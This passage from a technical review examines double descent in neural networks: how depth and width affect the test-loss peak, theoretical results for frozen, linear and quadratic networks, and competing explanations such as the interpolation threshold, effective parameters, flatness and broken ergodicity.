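Yet test error in the network with one hidden layer also had a small peak near 1,000 neurons. In the MNIST sweep of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the second descent began at about the width that parameter counting predicts. The hidden weights may have changed so little in the runs of Kuzborskij and colleagues that the networks behaved almost as if their hidden layers were frozen. If so, their results apply more to random-features networks than to networks that train every layer effectively.

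Depth did affect the height of the peak. The eigenvalue dropped more in the network with three wide layers than in the one with a single layer, and test error rose more around the same width. The three-layer network also had 3.5 times as many parameters at that width, so the comparison doesn't hold N fixed. The bottleneck network had by far the fewest parameters but the most redundant features, and its test error was higher. Widening the last layer could not make up for the information lost in the narrow layers before it.

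### The missing experiment

Literature searches found no depth sweep of small fully connected networks that starts below the threshold on a synthetic task, and no experiment that measures the test loss of such networks as depth changes at fixed N. Studies from 2026 still vary width. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) describes width sweeps on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 100% label noise, and Karakasis and Sidiropoulos varied the width of a single hidden layer on MNIST.

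Liu and Lu (2026) ran the closest recent synthetic experiment in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. Their task was modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They replaced some training labels with wrong answers and varied the width of one hidden layer from 17 to 4,097 neurons. Test error showed double descent with several activation functions, noise levels and optimizers. A stronger penalty on the weights moved the threshold to wider networks. A depth sweep would have to control for this penalty too, because it may restrict a deep network more than a shallow one.

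Width sweeps at more than one depth can partly substitute for experiments that add layers. Singh and colleagues found the peak near the same parameter count N with one and two hidden layers, and Spigler and colleagues saw similar patterns with two and five. These results suggest that, in shallow networks, depth affects the position of the peak mainly by adding parameters. They don't show what happens when added layers take a network past the interpolation threshold.

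Testing this on MNIST-1D would take little compute. With cross-entropy, its test loss peaks in width sweeps near N = 4,000. A network with hidden layers of 20 neurons has 1,030 parameters at L = 1 and gains 420 with each extra layer, so it would reach 3,970 parameters at eight layers and 4,390 at nine. If only the parameter count matters, test loss should peak around there and fall again as the network gets deeper. A network with one hidden layer of 78 neurons has 3,988 parameters, so it would provide a comparison at nearly the same N. The experimenter would need to tune the learning rate at each depth, report the training loss, and repeat the sweep with the special starting weights. If changing only the starting weights moved or removed the peak, that would suggest the peak was caused by training rather than capacity.

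## Mathematical results for networks with many layers

Without a depth sweep that crosses the threshold on a small synthetic task, mathematical results are the best guide to how depth might affect the peak. None of the results below covers a network with several trained nonlinear layers and no penalty on its weights. Each assumes frozen hidden layers, no nonlinear function, a single hidden layer, or a particular penalty. Most concern regression with squared loss, not classification.

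### Frozen random layers

A deep random-features network has several hidden layers with random, frozen weights, and training changes only the output weights. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi, 2023) derives the exact test loss of such networks for regression with squared loss and a penalty on the output weights. The formulas hold in the limit where the number of inputs d, the number of training examples n and the widths all grow in proportion. The proof requires an odd activation function, such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU.

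They proved that such a network has the same training and test loss as a simpler one, in which each layer is linear but adds random noise:

layer output = a × (W × layer input) + b × noise

Here W contains the layer's random weights, and a and b depend on the nonlinear function and the layer's position. For tanh neurons and inputs of variance 1, a is 0.61 and b is 0.17 in the first hidden layer, while a is 0.76 and b is 0.08 in the second. Mei and Montanari had used the same kind of replacement for a single layer.

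Depth acts by changing the covariance of the features, which describes how much the last hidden layer's outputs vary in each direction. If one layer's outputs have covariance R, the next layer's outputs have covariance

a² W R Wᵀ + b² I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the first hidden layer has four times as many tanh neurons as there are inputs. Its outputs vary strongly in d directions, with variances between about 0.4 and 3.3. In the other 3d directions they contain only noise, with a variance of 0.03. Each further layer stretches some directions and shrinks others.

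The number of trained weights depends only on the width of the last hidden layer. Adding a frozen layer of the same width therefore leaves the interpolation threshold at h = n, but it can change the test loss on either side of it.

Bosch and colleagues compared tanh networks with one and two hidden layers of equal width, using 1.5 training examples per input. The network with two layers had a lower test loss at every width they plotted. However, in their theory each label is a noisy weighted sum of the network's own last-layer outputs. Changing the depth changes the task, so this result doesn't show that a deeper network would do better on a fixed task.

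Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, kept the task fixed. Their labels came from a network with one hidden layer of 2d neurons. They fitted these labels with networks that had one to six frozen hidden layers of 4d neurons each, using squared loss and a small penalty. They varied the number of training examples instead of the width.

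The test loss had two peaks. The first was at n = d, where there are just enough examples to determine the directions that carry the signal. The second was at n = 4d, where the number of examples equals the width and the network uses the noise directions to fit the labels. Noise acts like a penalty at the first peak, so more noise shrinks that peak, but it also makes the second peak worse.

Adding layers changed the height of both peaks but not their positions. With tanh neurons, the total noise fell with depth, and deeper networks had a higher peak at n = d and a lower one at n = 4d. With neurons that were linear except for a cut-off at large values, the noise rose with depth, and the peaks changed in the opposite directions. So even in this simple model, whether depth raises a peak depends on the nonlinear function.

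Schröder and colleagues proved their formula for squared loss when the labels come from the network's own frozen layers. For other tasks and losses, including logistic loss for classification, they conjectured a formula that closely matches simulations with 1,000 inputs. Their logistic-loss simulations used two frozen hidden layers, so they do not show how classification error changes with depth.

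### Linear networks with frozen hidden layers

Without a nonlinear function, a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) uses such networks to compare frozen hidden layers with trained ones. The task is regression with normally distributed inputs. Each label is a weighted sum of the inputs, with or without noise.

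Training in this analysis starts from a normal distribution over the trainable weights, keeps only the settings that fit the training labels as closely as possible, and draws one at random. It does not use gradient descent. The error is the average squared gap between the resulting input weights and the true ones.

When the hidden layers are frozen, the error can peak as the width changes, even if the labels contain no noise. For one hidden layer and n < d, their formula gives

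- below the threshold (h < n): n(d − h) / (d(n − h))
- above the threshold (h > n): (1 − n/d)(2 − n/h + n/(h − n))

The second line assumes that the network's initial input weights are as large on average as the true ones. The errors below are for 100 inputs and 80 examples. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Width of the frozen layer | Error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 |
| 40 | 1.20 |
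| 60 | 1.60 |
| 78 | 8.80 |
| 82 | 8.20 |
| 100 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 |

The error rises from the start to a peak at h = n, so there is no first descent, as in linear regression with equally important features.

With several frozen layers, the error peaks when the narrowest layer's width equals n, provided that this layer is narrower than the input. The order of the layers makes no difference. If all the layers are wider than the input, the error diverges only at n = d, and only when the labels are noisy.

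Adding layers of the same width doesn't move the peak, but it changes the error elsewhere. In the example above, a network with no hidden layer has an error of 0.40. One, two and three frozen layers of width 200 raise this to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.64. If the network's input weights are typically twice as large before training, the errors with zero to three layers are 1.00, 0.81, 0.75 and 0.77. The error is then lowest with two layers, and it follows a U-shaped curve as depth increases, without crossing a threshold.

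### Linear networks with every layer trained

The peak in width disappears when training changes every layer. A linear network with a single hidden neuron can already represent any weighted sum of its inputs, so extra width doesn't help it fit more data. A linear network with 100 inputs and ten hidden neurons has 1,010 weights but can't fit 150 random labels, so the parameter count N doesn't predict the threshold in such a network.

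With noisy labels, the error of a fully trained linear network still diverges at n = d, as in ordinary linear regression. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that the best hidden width is always either the largest or the smallest possible. In very wide networks, training the hidden layers makes only a small difference, because the first correction to the infinite-width error is the same whether those layers are frozen or trained. The group's results come from the replica method, which is not rigorous, but they agree with simulations and other calculations.

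Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, later found exact formulas for fully trained linear networks of any width and depth. They also draw networks at random from those that fit the data, and leave gradient descent to future work. For n < d, they split the learned input weights into two parts:

- One part lies in the directions that the training inputs span. The training labels determine it completely, and it equals the minimum-norm solution at every width and depth.
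- The other part lies in the remaining directions, about which the training examples give no direct information. Its direction is random, and only its length depends on the architecture.

When a network is much wider than both its depth and its number of examples, the length depends on a single quantity, which they call the effective depth:

effective depth = L × n / h

Ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 100 examples give an effective depth of 1. Doubling the depth has the same effect as halving the width. At an effective depth of zero, the length keeps its typical value from before training. As the effective depth grows, the length approaches a value estimated from the training labels. If the estimated squared length is four times the starting value, the actual squared length is 2.2 times the starting value at an effective depth of 1 and 3.6 times at 10.

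Hanin and Zlokapa call the limit of large effective depth optimal because it makes the training data most probable, not because it gives the lowest test loss. Averaging many sampled networks cancels the random parts and leaves the minimum-norm solution, so the average prediction doesn't depend on depth or width.

The theorem on double descent covers networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, and shallower networks whose starting weights are tuned to the data. With n examples and d inputs, label noise of variance s adds s/(1 − n/d) to the error when n < d, and s/(n/d − 1) when n > d. For d = 100 and s = 1, this is 10 at n = 90 and 100 at n = 99. The error diverges at n = d, regardless of width or depth.

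Linear networks trained by gradient descent can behave differently from networks with fixed features, because training changes their features. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares the features after one training step with the initial random features. For regression, whether the learned features predict better depends on how strong one dominant signal in the data is and how closely it aligns with the true weights.

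### Linear convolutional networks: a U-shape without a threshold

Nichani and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the U-shaped curves in their image experiments. They analyze infinitely wide linear convolutional networks in which gradient descent trains every layer on squared loss. As in their infinite-width experiments, the trained network makes the same predictions as a regression based on a fixed measure of similarity. For two inputs x and x′, this measure is xᵀΘx′. The matrix Θ sets how much each pair of pixels counts, and depth affects the predictions only through Θ.

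Each added layer applies the same linear map to Θ and rescales the result. For a one-dimensional image with zero padding and a filter three pixels wide, the map replaces each entry of Θ with the sum of that entry and its two neighbours on the same diagonal.

For a four-pixel image and a network that averages the outputs of its last convolutional layer, every entry of Θ is 1 at depth zero, so the regression uses only the total brightness. After two layers, the largest entry is 8 for a pixel paired with itself, 7 for adjacent pixels, 4 for pixels two apart and 1 for pixels three apart. After 50 layers, the largest entry for adjacent pixels is less than 2% of the largest for a pixel paired with itself. A very deep network therefore does not use relationships between pixels, while one of intermediate depth combines nearby pixels.

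The number of examples is smaller than the number of pixels, and the regression fits all the training labels at every depth. Two results connect Θ to the test loss:

- The variance is at least sn/(d − n − 1), the noise term of least squares above the threshold. It reaches this minimum only when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the inputs' covariance.
- If β is the vector of true weights, moving Θ towards ββᵀ never increases the bias.

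If added layers first bring Θ closer to ββᵀ and then take it further away, the bias can fall and then rise. The theorems do not guarantee this for every task. If the filter wraps around the edges of the image, Θ does not change with depth. A linear fully connected network of infinite width also has the same Θ at every depth, so this explanation does not apply to it.

Nichani and colleagues tested the idea on 50 zeros and 50 ones from MNIST. They defined the true weights as a set that fits all 100 images exactly, trained on ten images at a time, and measured squared loss on all 100. The loss was U-shaped in depth and was lowest near the depth where Θ was closest to ββᵀ. The labels had no noise, so the loss at every depth came entirely from bias.

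### Quadratic networks with a trained hidden layer

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies a network with only one hidden layer, but gradient descent trains its hidden weights. Each neuron squares its total input, and the output weights are fixed and equal. A similar teacher network generates the labels, and training minimizes squared loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. The widths of both networks grow in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d².

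The output depends on the hidden weights only through a symmetric d × d matrix, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, whether the network has 100 neurons and 10,000 weights or 1,000 neurons and 100,000 weights. Above a critical width, which is smaller than d, gradient descent finds the best matrix of this kind. Adding neurons beyond this width does not change the trained function, so test loss should level off as width increases.

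When the labels are noisy, the squared error shows double descent as the number of training examples grows. Martin and colleagues derive an interpolation threshold for a vanishingly small penalty, and it appears to coincide with the peak. This supports the link between the peak and the threshold in a network that learns its features, but they vary the number of training examples, not width or depth. They use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and check the results against simulations, mostly with 100 inputs.

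### A peak caused by regularization

Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that the error of a multilayer regression network can fall, rise and fall again as its width grows. Training changes every layer to minimize squared loss plus a slight variant of the basic path penalty. The basic penalty multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then adds up the products.

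The upper bound on the error has two parts. One is the error from approximating the true function, which falls as the network widens. The other grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on width. Yu also proves lower bounds showing that the error itself peaks, not just its upper bound. As the number of examples grows, the error at the peak becomes arbitrarily large relative to both the earlier minimum and the error of very wide networks.

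The rise comes from the penalty, which the theory sets high enough at every width to prevent the network from fitting noise. Below the threshold, the required penalty increases with width and pulls the network's output further from the true function. For example, if a single weight has a true value of 1 and training minimizes ½(w − 1)² + λ|w|, the solution is w = 1 − λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, even though there is no noise to fit.

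Yu also proves that no penalty of constant strength can both keep the theory's guarantees near the threshold and reach the low error of very wide networks. This result applies only to what the theory can guarantee, so some constant penalties may still avoid a peak in practice.

Yu does not claim that this mechanism explains double descent in networks trained without explicit regularization. Training loss could help distinguish the two effects. A strong path penalty shrinks a network's output, so the network fails to fit its training labels, whereas the peaks in the width experiments occurred where networks first fitted their training data.

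### Which results apply to small trained classifiers

The results make different assumptions and do not all vary the same quantity:

| Source | Weights that training changes | Main simplification | Where the error peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | Output layer | Frozen random layers | n = d and n = h |
| Zavatone-Veth and colleagues | Output layer | No nonlinear function | n = narrowest width, or n = d |
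| Hanin and Zlokapa | All layers | No nonlinear function | n = d |
| Nichani and colleagues | All layers | Linear, infinitely wide | No peak, but a U-shape in depth |
| Martin and colleagues | Hidden layer | One layer of squaring neurons | Near a threshold in n |
| Yu | All layers | Path penalty that depends on width | Where the required penalty is most severe |

The random-features results are most relevant to classifiers whose hidden weights barely move during training, as may have happened in the MNIST experiments of Kuzborskij and colleagues. The threshold for deep random features occurs at the last-layer width where those networks' features became nearly redundant. The rule about the narrowest layer does not carry over, because the bottleneck network behaved like the others. Nonlinear neurons, unlike linear ones, can produce many independent features from a narrow layer.

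For classifiers that train every layer, the linear results are useful mainly as counterexamples, showing that N can grow without moving the threshold and that depth can change the error without creating a peak. Huang and Deng compare the interpolation threshold to a phase transition at which the variance of the trained model diverges. The frozen networks have such a transition as their width changes, but fully trained linear networks do not.

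The quadratic network is closer to a small trained classifier because its hidden layer learns, but its depth is fixed and it uses squared loss. The convolutional theorem suggests why extra layers might hurt performance on images. Yu's theorem applies only to networks with the prescribed penalty. Schröder and colleagues conjectured the only exact formula for cross-entropy among these results, and it requires frozen hidden layers. None of these results predicts where the test loss of a small, fully trained ReLU classifier should peak as layers are added.

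## Tests of the explanation: does the interpolation threshold cause the peak?

Most of the evidence linking the peak to the interpolation threshold is that the two occur at about the same network size. A proper test is to change the threshold and measure what happens to the peak. If the threshold causes the peak, any change that moves the threshold should also move the peak, and any change that stops a network from fitting label noise should shrink or remove the peak. The explanation fails if either prediction is false.

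### Moving the threshold

The parity experiments of Spigler and colleagues support the first prediction in small networks, because the peak followed the threshold as the training set grew. Nakkiran and colleagues used larger networks and moved the threshold in more ways than any small synthetic experiment has. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which its average training error stays below a small tolerance. Because the procedure includes the optimizer and the length of training, a network's effective complexity can change while its parameter count stays fixed. The threshold is where effective complexity equals the number of training examples, n.

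"Deep Double Descent" reports experiments with 18-layer ResNets, five-layer convolutional networks and translation transformers. The experiments varied model size by changing width, never depth. On images, adding label noise, adding training examples and using data augmentation each moved both the interpolation threshold and the peak in test error towards wider networks. Data augmentation replaces each image with randomly altered copies, which gives the network more to fit.

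Varying label noise is the least convincing of these tests, because it also gives the network more wrong labels to fit. Augmentation is more convincing because it leaves the labels unchanged. Varying training time is better still, because the network and the data can stay fixed. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and fell again as training continued. For a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data, test error fell and then rose. For a network too small to fit the data, it fell throughout. The parameter count N stayed constant in each run, so N alone can't determine where the peak appears.

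Moving the interpolation threshold can make extra data harmful, as in Kini and Thrampoulidis's linear classifiers. For some transformer sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 examples raised the test loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues generalize from these results to the hypothesis that any change that increases effective complexity should reduce test error when effective complexity is well below or well above n. When it is close to n, the same change may raise or lower test error. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows either outcome near the threshold and doesn't specify how close to n counts as near.

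The hypothesis does apply to depth, though, because adding layers is one way to increase effective complexity. In the plain convolutional networks of Nichani and colleagues, test accuracy kept falling as layers were added, even after the networks fitted every training image. This result is consistent with the hypothesis only if the extra layers reduced the number of images the networks could fit, or if the range near the threshold covers all those depths, but Nichani and colleagues measured neither that number nor that range.

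Effective complexity is also hard to measure, and Allerbo and Schön (2026) argue in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that it is often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterized models. Measuring it requires enlarging the training set until the network fails to fit it, and for a large network this may take more labelled data than exists.

### Penalizing large weights

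A penalty on the squared weights tests the second prediction because it discourages fitting noise. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, for certain linear regressions with isotropic data (inputs that vary equally in every direction), the best penalty makes test performance improve steadily as either the model or the training set grows.

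The earlier regression with 100 examples and 1,000 equally important features shows the size of the effect. The right-hand column uses the standard large-sample formula for the best penalty at each size.

| Features used | Excess loss, no penalty | Excess loss, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 9.96 |
| 100 | Infinite | 9.92 |
| 200 | 18 | 9.83 |
| 1,000 | 9.11 | 9.10 |

The peak disappears, and almost nothing changes at 1,000 features, where little correction is needed. The loss stays high at every model size because 100 examples are too few to learn much about 1,000 equally important features.

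Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues also found in experiments that tuned penalties can reduce double descent in neural networks. But the penalty has to suit each model size, because a fixed one may be too weak near the threshold. In Yu's theorem on path-regularized networks, the penalty itself causes the peak by shrinking the output.

Weak penalties reveal a complication. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, analysed linear regression with α parameters per training example, label noise of variance s and a weak penalty λ. Near the threshold, and with every example used at each step, the test loss is approximately

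s / √((1 − α)² + 4λ)

At α = 1 and s = 1, this is 5 for λ = 0.01 and 50 for λ = 0.0001. With any positive penalty, the regression never fits its noisy labels exactly, so it has no strict interpolation threshold, but it still has a peak. A more detailed calculation, which their simulations confirm, shows that a stronger penalty moves the peak towards smaller models. The threshold explanation predicts a move towards larger models, because a penalty makes fitting harder. The shift is small, but it suggests that the peak marks the size at which the solution is most sensitive to noise, and not exactly the size at which training loss reaches zero.

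### Averaging many networks

An experimenter can train several networks of the same size from different random initial weights until each one fits the training data, then average their outputs. The average also fits the training data, but it loses most of the effect of each network's initial weights.

Geiger and colleagues explained the second descent in fully connected networks of fixed depth by averaging the outputs of many networks. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the typical distance between one network's output and this average shrinks as N to the power −1/4, where N is the number of parameters, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many parameters. Past the threshold, the test error of the average changes only weakly with width. Most of the second descent in these networks is therefore a decline in random variation between networks, and the average prediction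 is already good when the networks are fairly small.

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) recommends averaging the outputs of networks a few times larger than the interpolation threshold, which performs almost as well as possible. Averaging is much less useful very close to the threshold, because the individual outputs vary too much. Under hinge loss without early stopping, the size of the output appears to grow without limit as the number of parameters, N, approaches the threshold from above.

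No small synthetic experiment found so far measures how many networks must be averaged to remove the peak, but *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* tests this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With 20% label noise, test error no longer rose between two widths near the peak when 32 or more networks were averaged. With completely random labels, test loss still rose between two widths when 16 networks were averaged. Small ensembles may therefore leave part of the peak.

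The same paper also averages networks trained with random noise added to every step, so that their parameters keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one. With random labels, ordinary training gave a test loss of 8.66 at a width near the peak, while this average gave 2.30, the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. That is the best prediction for random labels, and every network in the sweep could produce it by setting its last layer to zero. The peak therefore can't come from networks being too small to represent that prediction. The noisy average is weaker evidence than ordinary averaging, because the added noise may have kept the networks from fitting their labels.

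These results change the second prediction. Preventing a network from fitting noise removes the peak, but averaging can also remove it from models that still fit the noise. Fitting noise is harmful near the threshold mainly because the few solutions there vary so much.

### A threshold without a peak

Averaged networks are one of several cases in which a model crosses the threshold without a peak in test loss. In the earlier two-cluster example with logistic loss, test error rose only slowly after the classes became separable. In linear regression, the test loss has no peak at p = n if the labels contain no noise and the model includes every relevant feature from the start, because there is no noise or missing signal to magnify.

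Reaching the threshold is therefore not enough to produce a peak. The solution becomes sensitive at the threshold, but a peak appears only if there is something for that sensitivity to amplify, such as label noise, missing information or random starting weights. This version of the explanation fits the evidence better, but it is harder to refute, because anyone can attribute a missing peak to a lack of noise. A fair test repeats the same sweep with and without noise.

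In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) compared clean and noisy labels, which the other small width sweeps did not do. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 5,000 neurons to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 MNIST images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels and four random seeds. With clean labels, test error fell steadily as the networks widened. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with noise and changed nothing else, test error showed double descent. This supports the view that the peak in error needs both the interpolation threshold and noise.

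### The objection to counting parameters

The same experiment also addressed a more basic objection, that parameter count is the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks. They argue that the method of adding parameters in these experiments changes exactly at the threshold, and that this change causes the second descent.

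Decision trees are the clearest example. The experimenter first adds parameters by letting a single tree grow more branches. Once that tree fits the data, it can't usefully grow further, so the experimenter adds more trees and averages them. The plot joins these two procedures into one curve, although growing a tree increases variance and averaging reduces it. In linear regression, the change happens automatically at the threshold. Below it, each new feature gives the model another direction in which to fit the labels. Above it, the model already has all n directions that the training set allows, and new features only change which directions those are.

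*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar criticism of Belkin and colleagues' neural network experiments, arguing that stopping training sooner above the threshold is enough to explain the drop in test error. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, with a new randomly initialized neuron added. Above it, each network started from scratch, and training stopped sooner.

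The criticism weakens that particular experiment, but it can't explain double descent in general. Nakkiran and colleagues trained each sweep for a fixed number of epochs or steps and still found a second descent. The criticism also doesn't apply to the exact formulas for linear regression, which involve no stopping rule.

### Effective parameters, step by step

If N is the wrong axis, the objection needs a better one. Curth and colleagues proposed a count of effective parameters, which measures how strongly a trained model's predictions depend on individual training labels. Jeffares and colleagues extended it to neural networks with squared loss and one output:

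1. They record every training step. A small step changes the network's output on an input x by approximately the learning rate times a weighted sum of the current training mistakes, each of which is a label minus an output.
2. Before training, the output doesn't depend on the labels. After one step it is a weighted sum of labels plus a constant, and each later step preserves this form. Adding up all the steps gives f(x) = a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ + c, where the weights a₁ to aₙ and the constant c depend on x.
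3. They square the n weights and add them up.
4. They average this sum over a set of inputs and multiply by n.

A model that always predicts the average label gives each of the n training labels a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has n effective parameters, and one that averages the nearest k labels has n/k.

The weights can also be large and opposite in sign. In the earlier two-example regression, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the output for a new input (1, 2) is −99 times the first label plus 100 times the second. This two-parameter model therefore has about 39,600 effective parameters at the new input. Adding the third feature, which is 0 for the new input, changes both weights to about 0.75 and reduces the number of effective parameters to 2.2.

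The choice of inputs in step 4 matters. In least squares with 100 examples and independent normal features, the average counts are:

| Features, p | Effective parameters on training inputs | Effective parameters on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

The count rises to n on the training inputs and stays there. On new inputs, it peaks near the threshold and then falls as p increases further, so by this measure the largest model is the simplest on unseen data.

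Jeffares and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. In the MNIST experiment, past the threshold, the gap between the two counts grew as test error fell. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of up to 400 neurons on two of the ten MNIST-1D classes, with 15% label noise. Past the threshold, test loss and the number of effective parameters both fell while N kept rising.

The stopping rule may have exaggerated the fall on MNIST, because training ended when a network classified every training example correctly. Wider networks probably reached that point in fewer steps, so individual labels had less time to influence the output. No such rule is described for MNIST-1D, only a run of 500 epochs, so early stopping probably isn't the whole explanation.

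### How much the new axis explains

Curth and colleagues found that the double descent curves for linear regression, trees and boosting became more traditional U-shaped curves when they plotted test error against effective parameters on new inputs. In linear regression, however, this follows partly from the definition of effective parameters. If the labels have independent noise of variance s, the noise in a prediction has variance s times the sum of the squared weights. The effective parameter count on new inputs is therefore n/s times the noise term in the test loss, so the two must rise and fall together.

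Allerbo and Schön make this criticism in general terms, arguing that the measure is essentially defined by generalization error. The measure is still informative about a trained network because its calculation doesn't use the test labels. But it describes the network's sensitivity without explaining what causes it.

Their own complexity measure compares the features that a model computes for two random inputs or, for a neural network, the gradients of its output with respect to its parameters. It equals 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is high when different inputs have unrelated features. With p independent normal features, it is 1 − 1/p, which is 0.98 at 50 features, 0.99 at 100 and 0.995 at 200. Because it rises steadily through the threshold, using it as the horizontal axis would stretch the curve without removing the peak. Whether double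 descent disappears therefore depends on how complexity is defined.

Neither measure predicts before training how adding layers will affect the network, but an experimenter could calculate both in a depth sweep. If the number of effective parameters on new inputs rose again as the experimenter added layers past the threshold, that would suggest depth was making the network more sensitive to its training labels.

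### Fragmented boundaries and sharp fits

Many quantities rise and fall with test error, and most of them can't be its cause. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) give a deliberately absurd example in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They rounded the parameters of networks that showed double descent and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance, but nobody would expect to improve a network by controlling the number of primes. Besides tracking test error, a useful explanation should predict what happens when an experimenter changes something new, such as depth.

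Somepalli and colleagues (2022) studied decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. They reported that in image classifiers near the threshold, these boundaries break into fragments, and that networks with different random starts produce different boundaries. One would expect fragmentation if fitting the last few training labels distorts the rest of the function.

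Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found related evidence in image classifiers, which are again larger than the small networks trained on synthetic tasks. They altered each training image slightly and measured how steeply the loss changed. This steepness peaked along with test error, and its peak was higher around images with wrong labels.

Gamba and colleagues also found that large networks confidently predict the wrong label over a wide region around a mislabeled image. This contradicts the common view that large networks tolerate noise by following the true pattern except for a narrow spike at each wrong label. In some cases, the researchers found that a smoother function did not predict better.

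Both accounts describe what the peak looks like in the space of inputs, and both are compatible with the threshold explanation. Neither leads to a separate prediction about depth. If deeper networks do worse because their boundaries are more fragmented, experimenters should see more fragments as they add layers, but neither account explains when that should happen.

### Flat solutions

Wilson attributes the second descent to an increase in the relative number of good solutions. A solution is flat if the parameters can move in most directions without raising the training loss much. Past the threshold, many parameter settings fit the data equally well. As N grows, flat settings take up a larger share of the space, so training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions tend to be simpler, meaning they can be stored with less information.

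Wilson measures flatness with effective dimensionality, which is the sum of k/(k + c) over the curvatures k of the training loss, where c is a positive constant. Sharply curved directions add almost 1 to the sum, and flat ones add almost 0. With c = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give an effective dimensionality of about 1.5.

Wilson's evidence comes from a width sweep of ResNets on CIFAR-100 and a linear model with many weakly informative features. In both, effective dimensionality and test loss rose up to the threshold and then fell. Wilson also cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones, which suggests that good solutions are common and can be found without gradient descent.

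Wilson acknowledges that flatness is an unreliable guide, because rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing any prediction. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training loss near the threshold was flat in every direction in their cross-entropy sweep. If so, effective dimensionality was low where Wilson's account requires it to be high.

The volume argument depends only on the number of parameters, so its simplest form predicts that adding layers helps as much as adding neurons. That doesn't fit the rise in test loss that Nichani and colleagues found in deep convolutional networks. Wilson could reply that depth changes which solutions are flat, but the account doesn't predict this.

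### Broken ergodicity

The last account uses the idea of ergodicity from physics. A system is ergodic if it eventually explores all the states available to it, so its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. Li and Goldenfeld show that linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent loses this property at the threshold. Below it, the trained weights don't depend on the starting weights. Above it, the n training examples constrain only n directions, and the weights keep their starting values in the rest. With α parameters per example, the fraction of directions in which the weights never change is (α − 1)/α, which is half when α is 2 and 90% when α is 10.

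With no penalty, the test loss below the threshold follows the earlier least-squares formula. Above it, the final test loss, including noise in the test labels, is

C(α − 1)/α + sα/(α − 1)

Here C is the average squared size of the true weights plus that of the starting weights, which were zero in the earlier formula. The second term falls as the model grows, because the noise affects a smaller share of the directions. According to Li and Goldenfeld, this persistent memory is why large models can fit noise without much harm.

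Memory of the starting weights can also increase the loss, through the first term. Suppose that s = 1 and the true weights have an average square of 1. If training starts from zero, the loss falls from 11.1 at α = 1.1 to 2.5 at α = 2 and 2.0 at α = 10. If the starting weights have a variance of 4, the loss at the same values of α falls from 11.5 to 4.5 and then rises to 5.6. The model retains part of a poor starting point, which may also explain the late rise in Kim and colleagues' frozen networks.

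The theory also predicts how long the peak takes to form. Training takes 100 times longer to settle when the model is ten times closer to the threshold. At the threshold itself, the test loss keeps growing as the square root of training time. Simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 examples agree closely with these formulas, so this account has more precise support than the others, but only for a model with no hidden layers. Li and Goldenfeld conjecture that similar behaviour is likely in other architectures, perhaps with different growth rates, but they don't specify how the rates would depend on depth.

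### Does double descent matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent is rarely a practical problem. Engineers normally use weight penalties or early stopping, which can remove the peak, and published studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore see little value in explaining double descent for its own sake, and want researchers to favour explanations that also apply elsewhere.

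The absence of a peak in language models is weaker evidence than it appears. Wilson notes that many large language models are not overparameterized, and a sweep that stays below the threshold can't show a second descent. The argument is also weaker for small tasks, because someone who trains unpenalized networks on a few thousand noisy examples may well choose a size near the peak.

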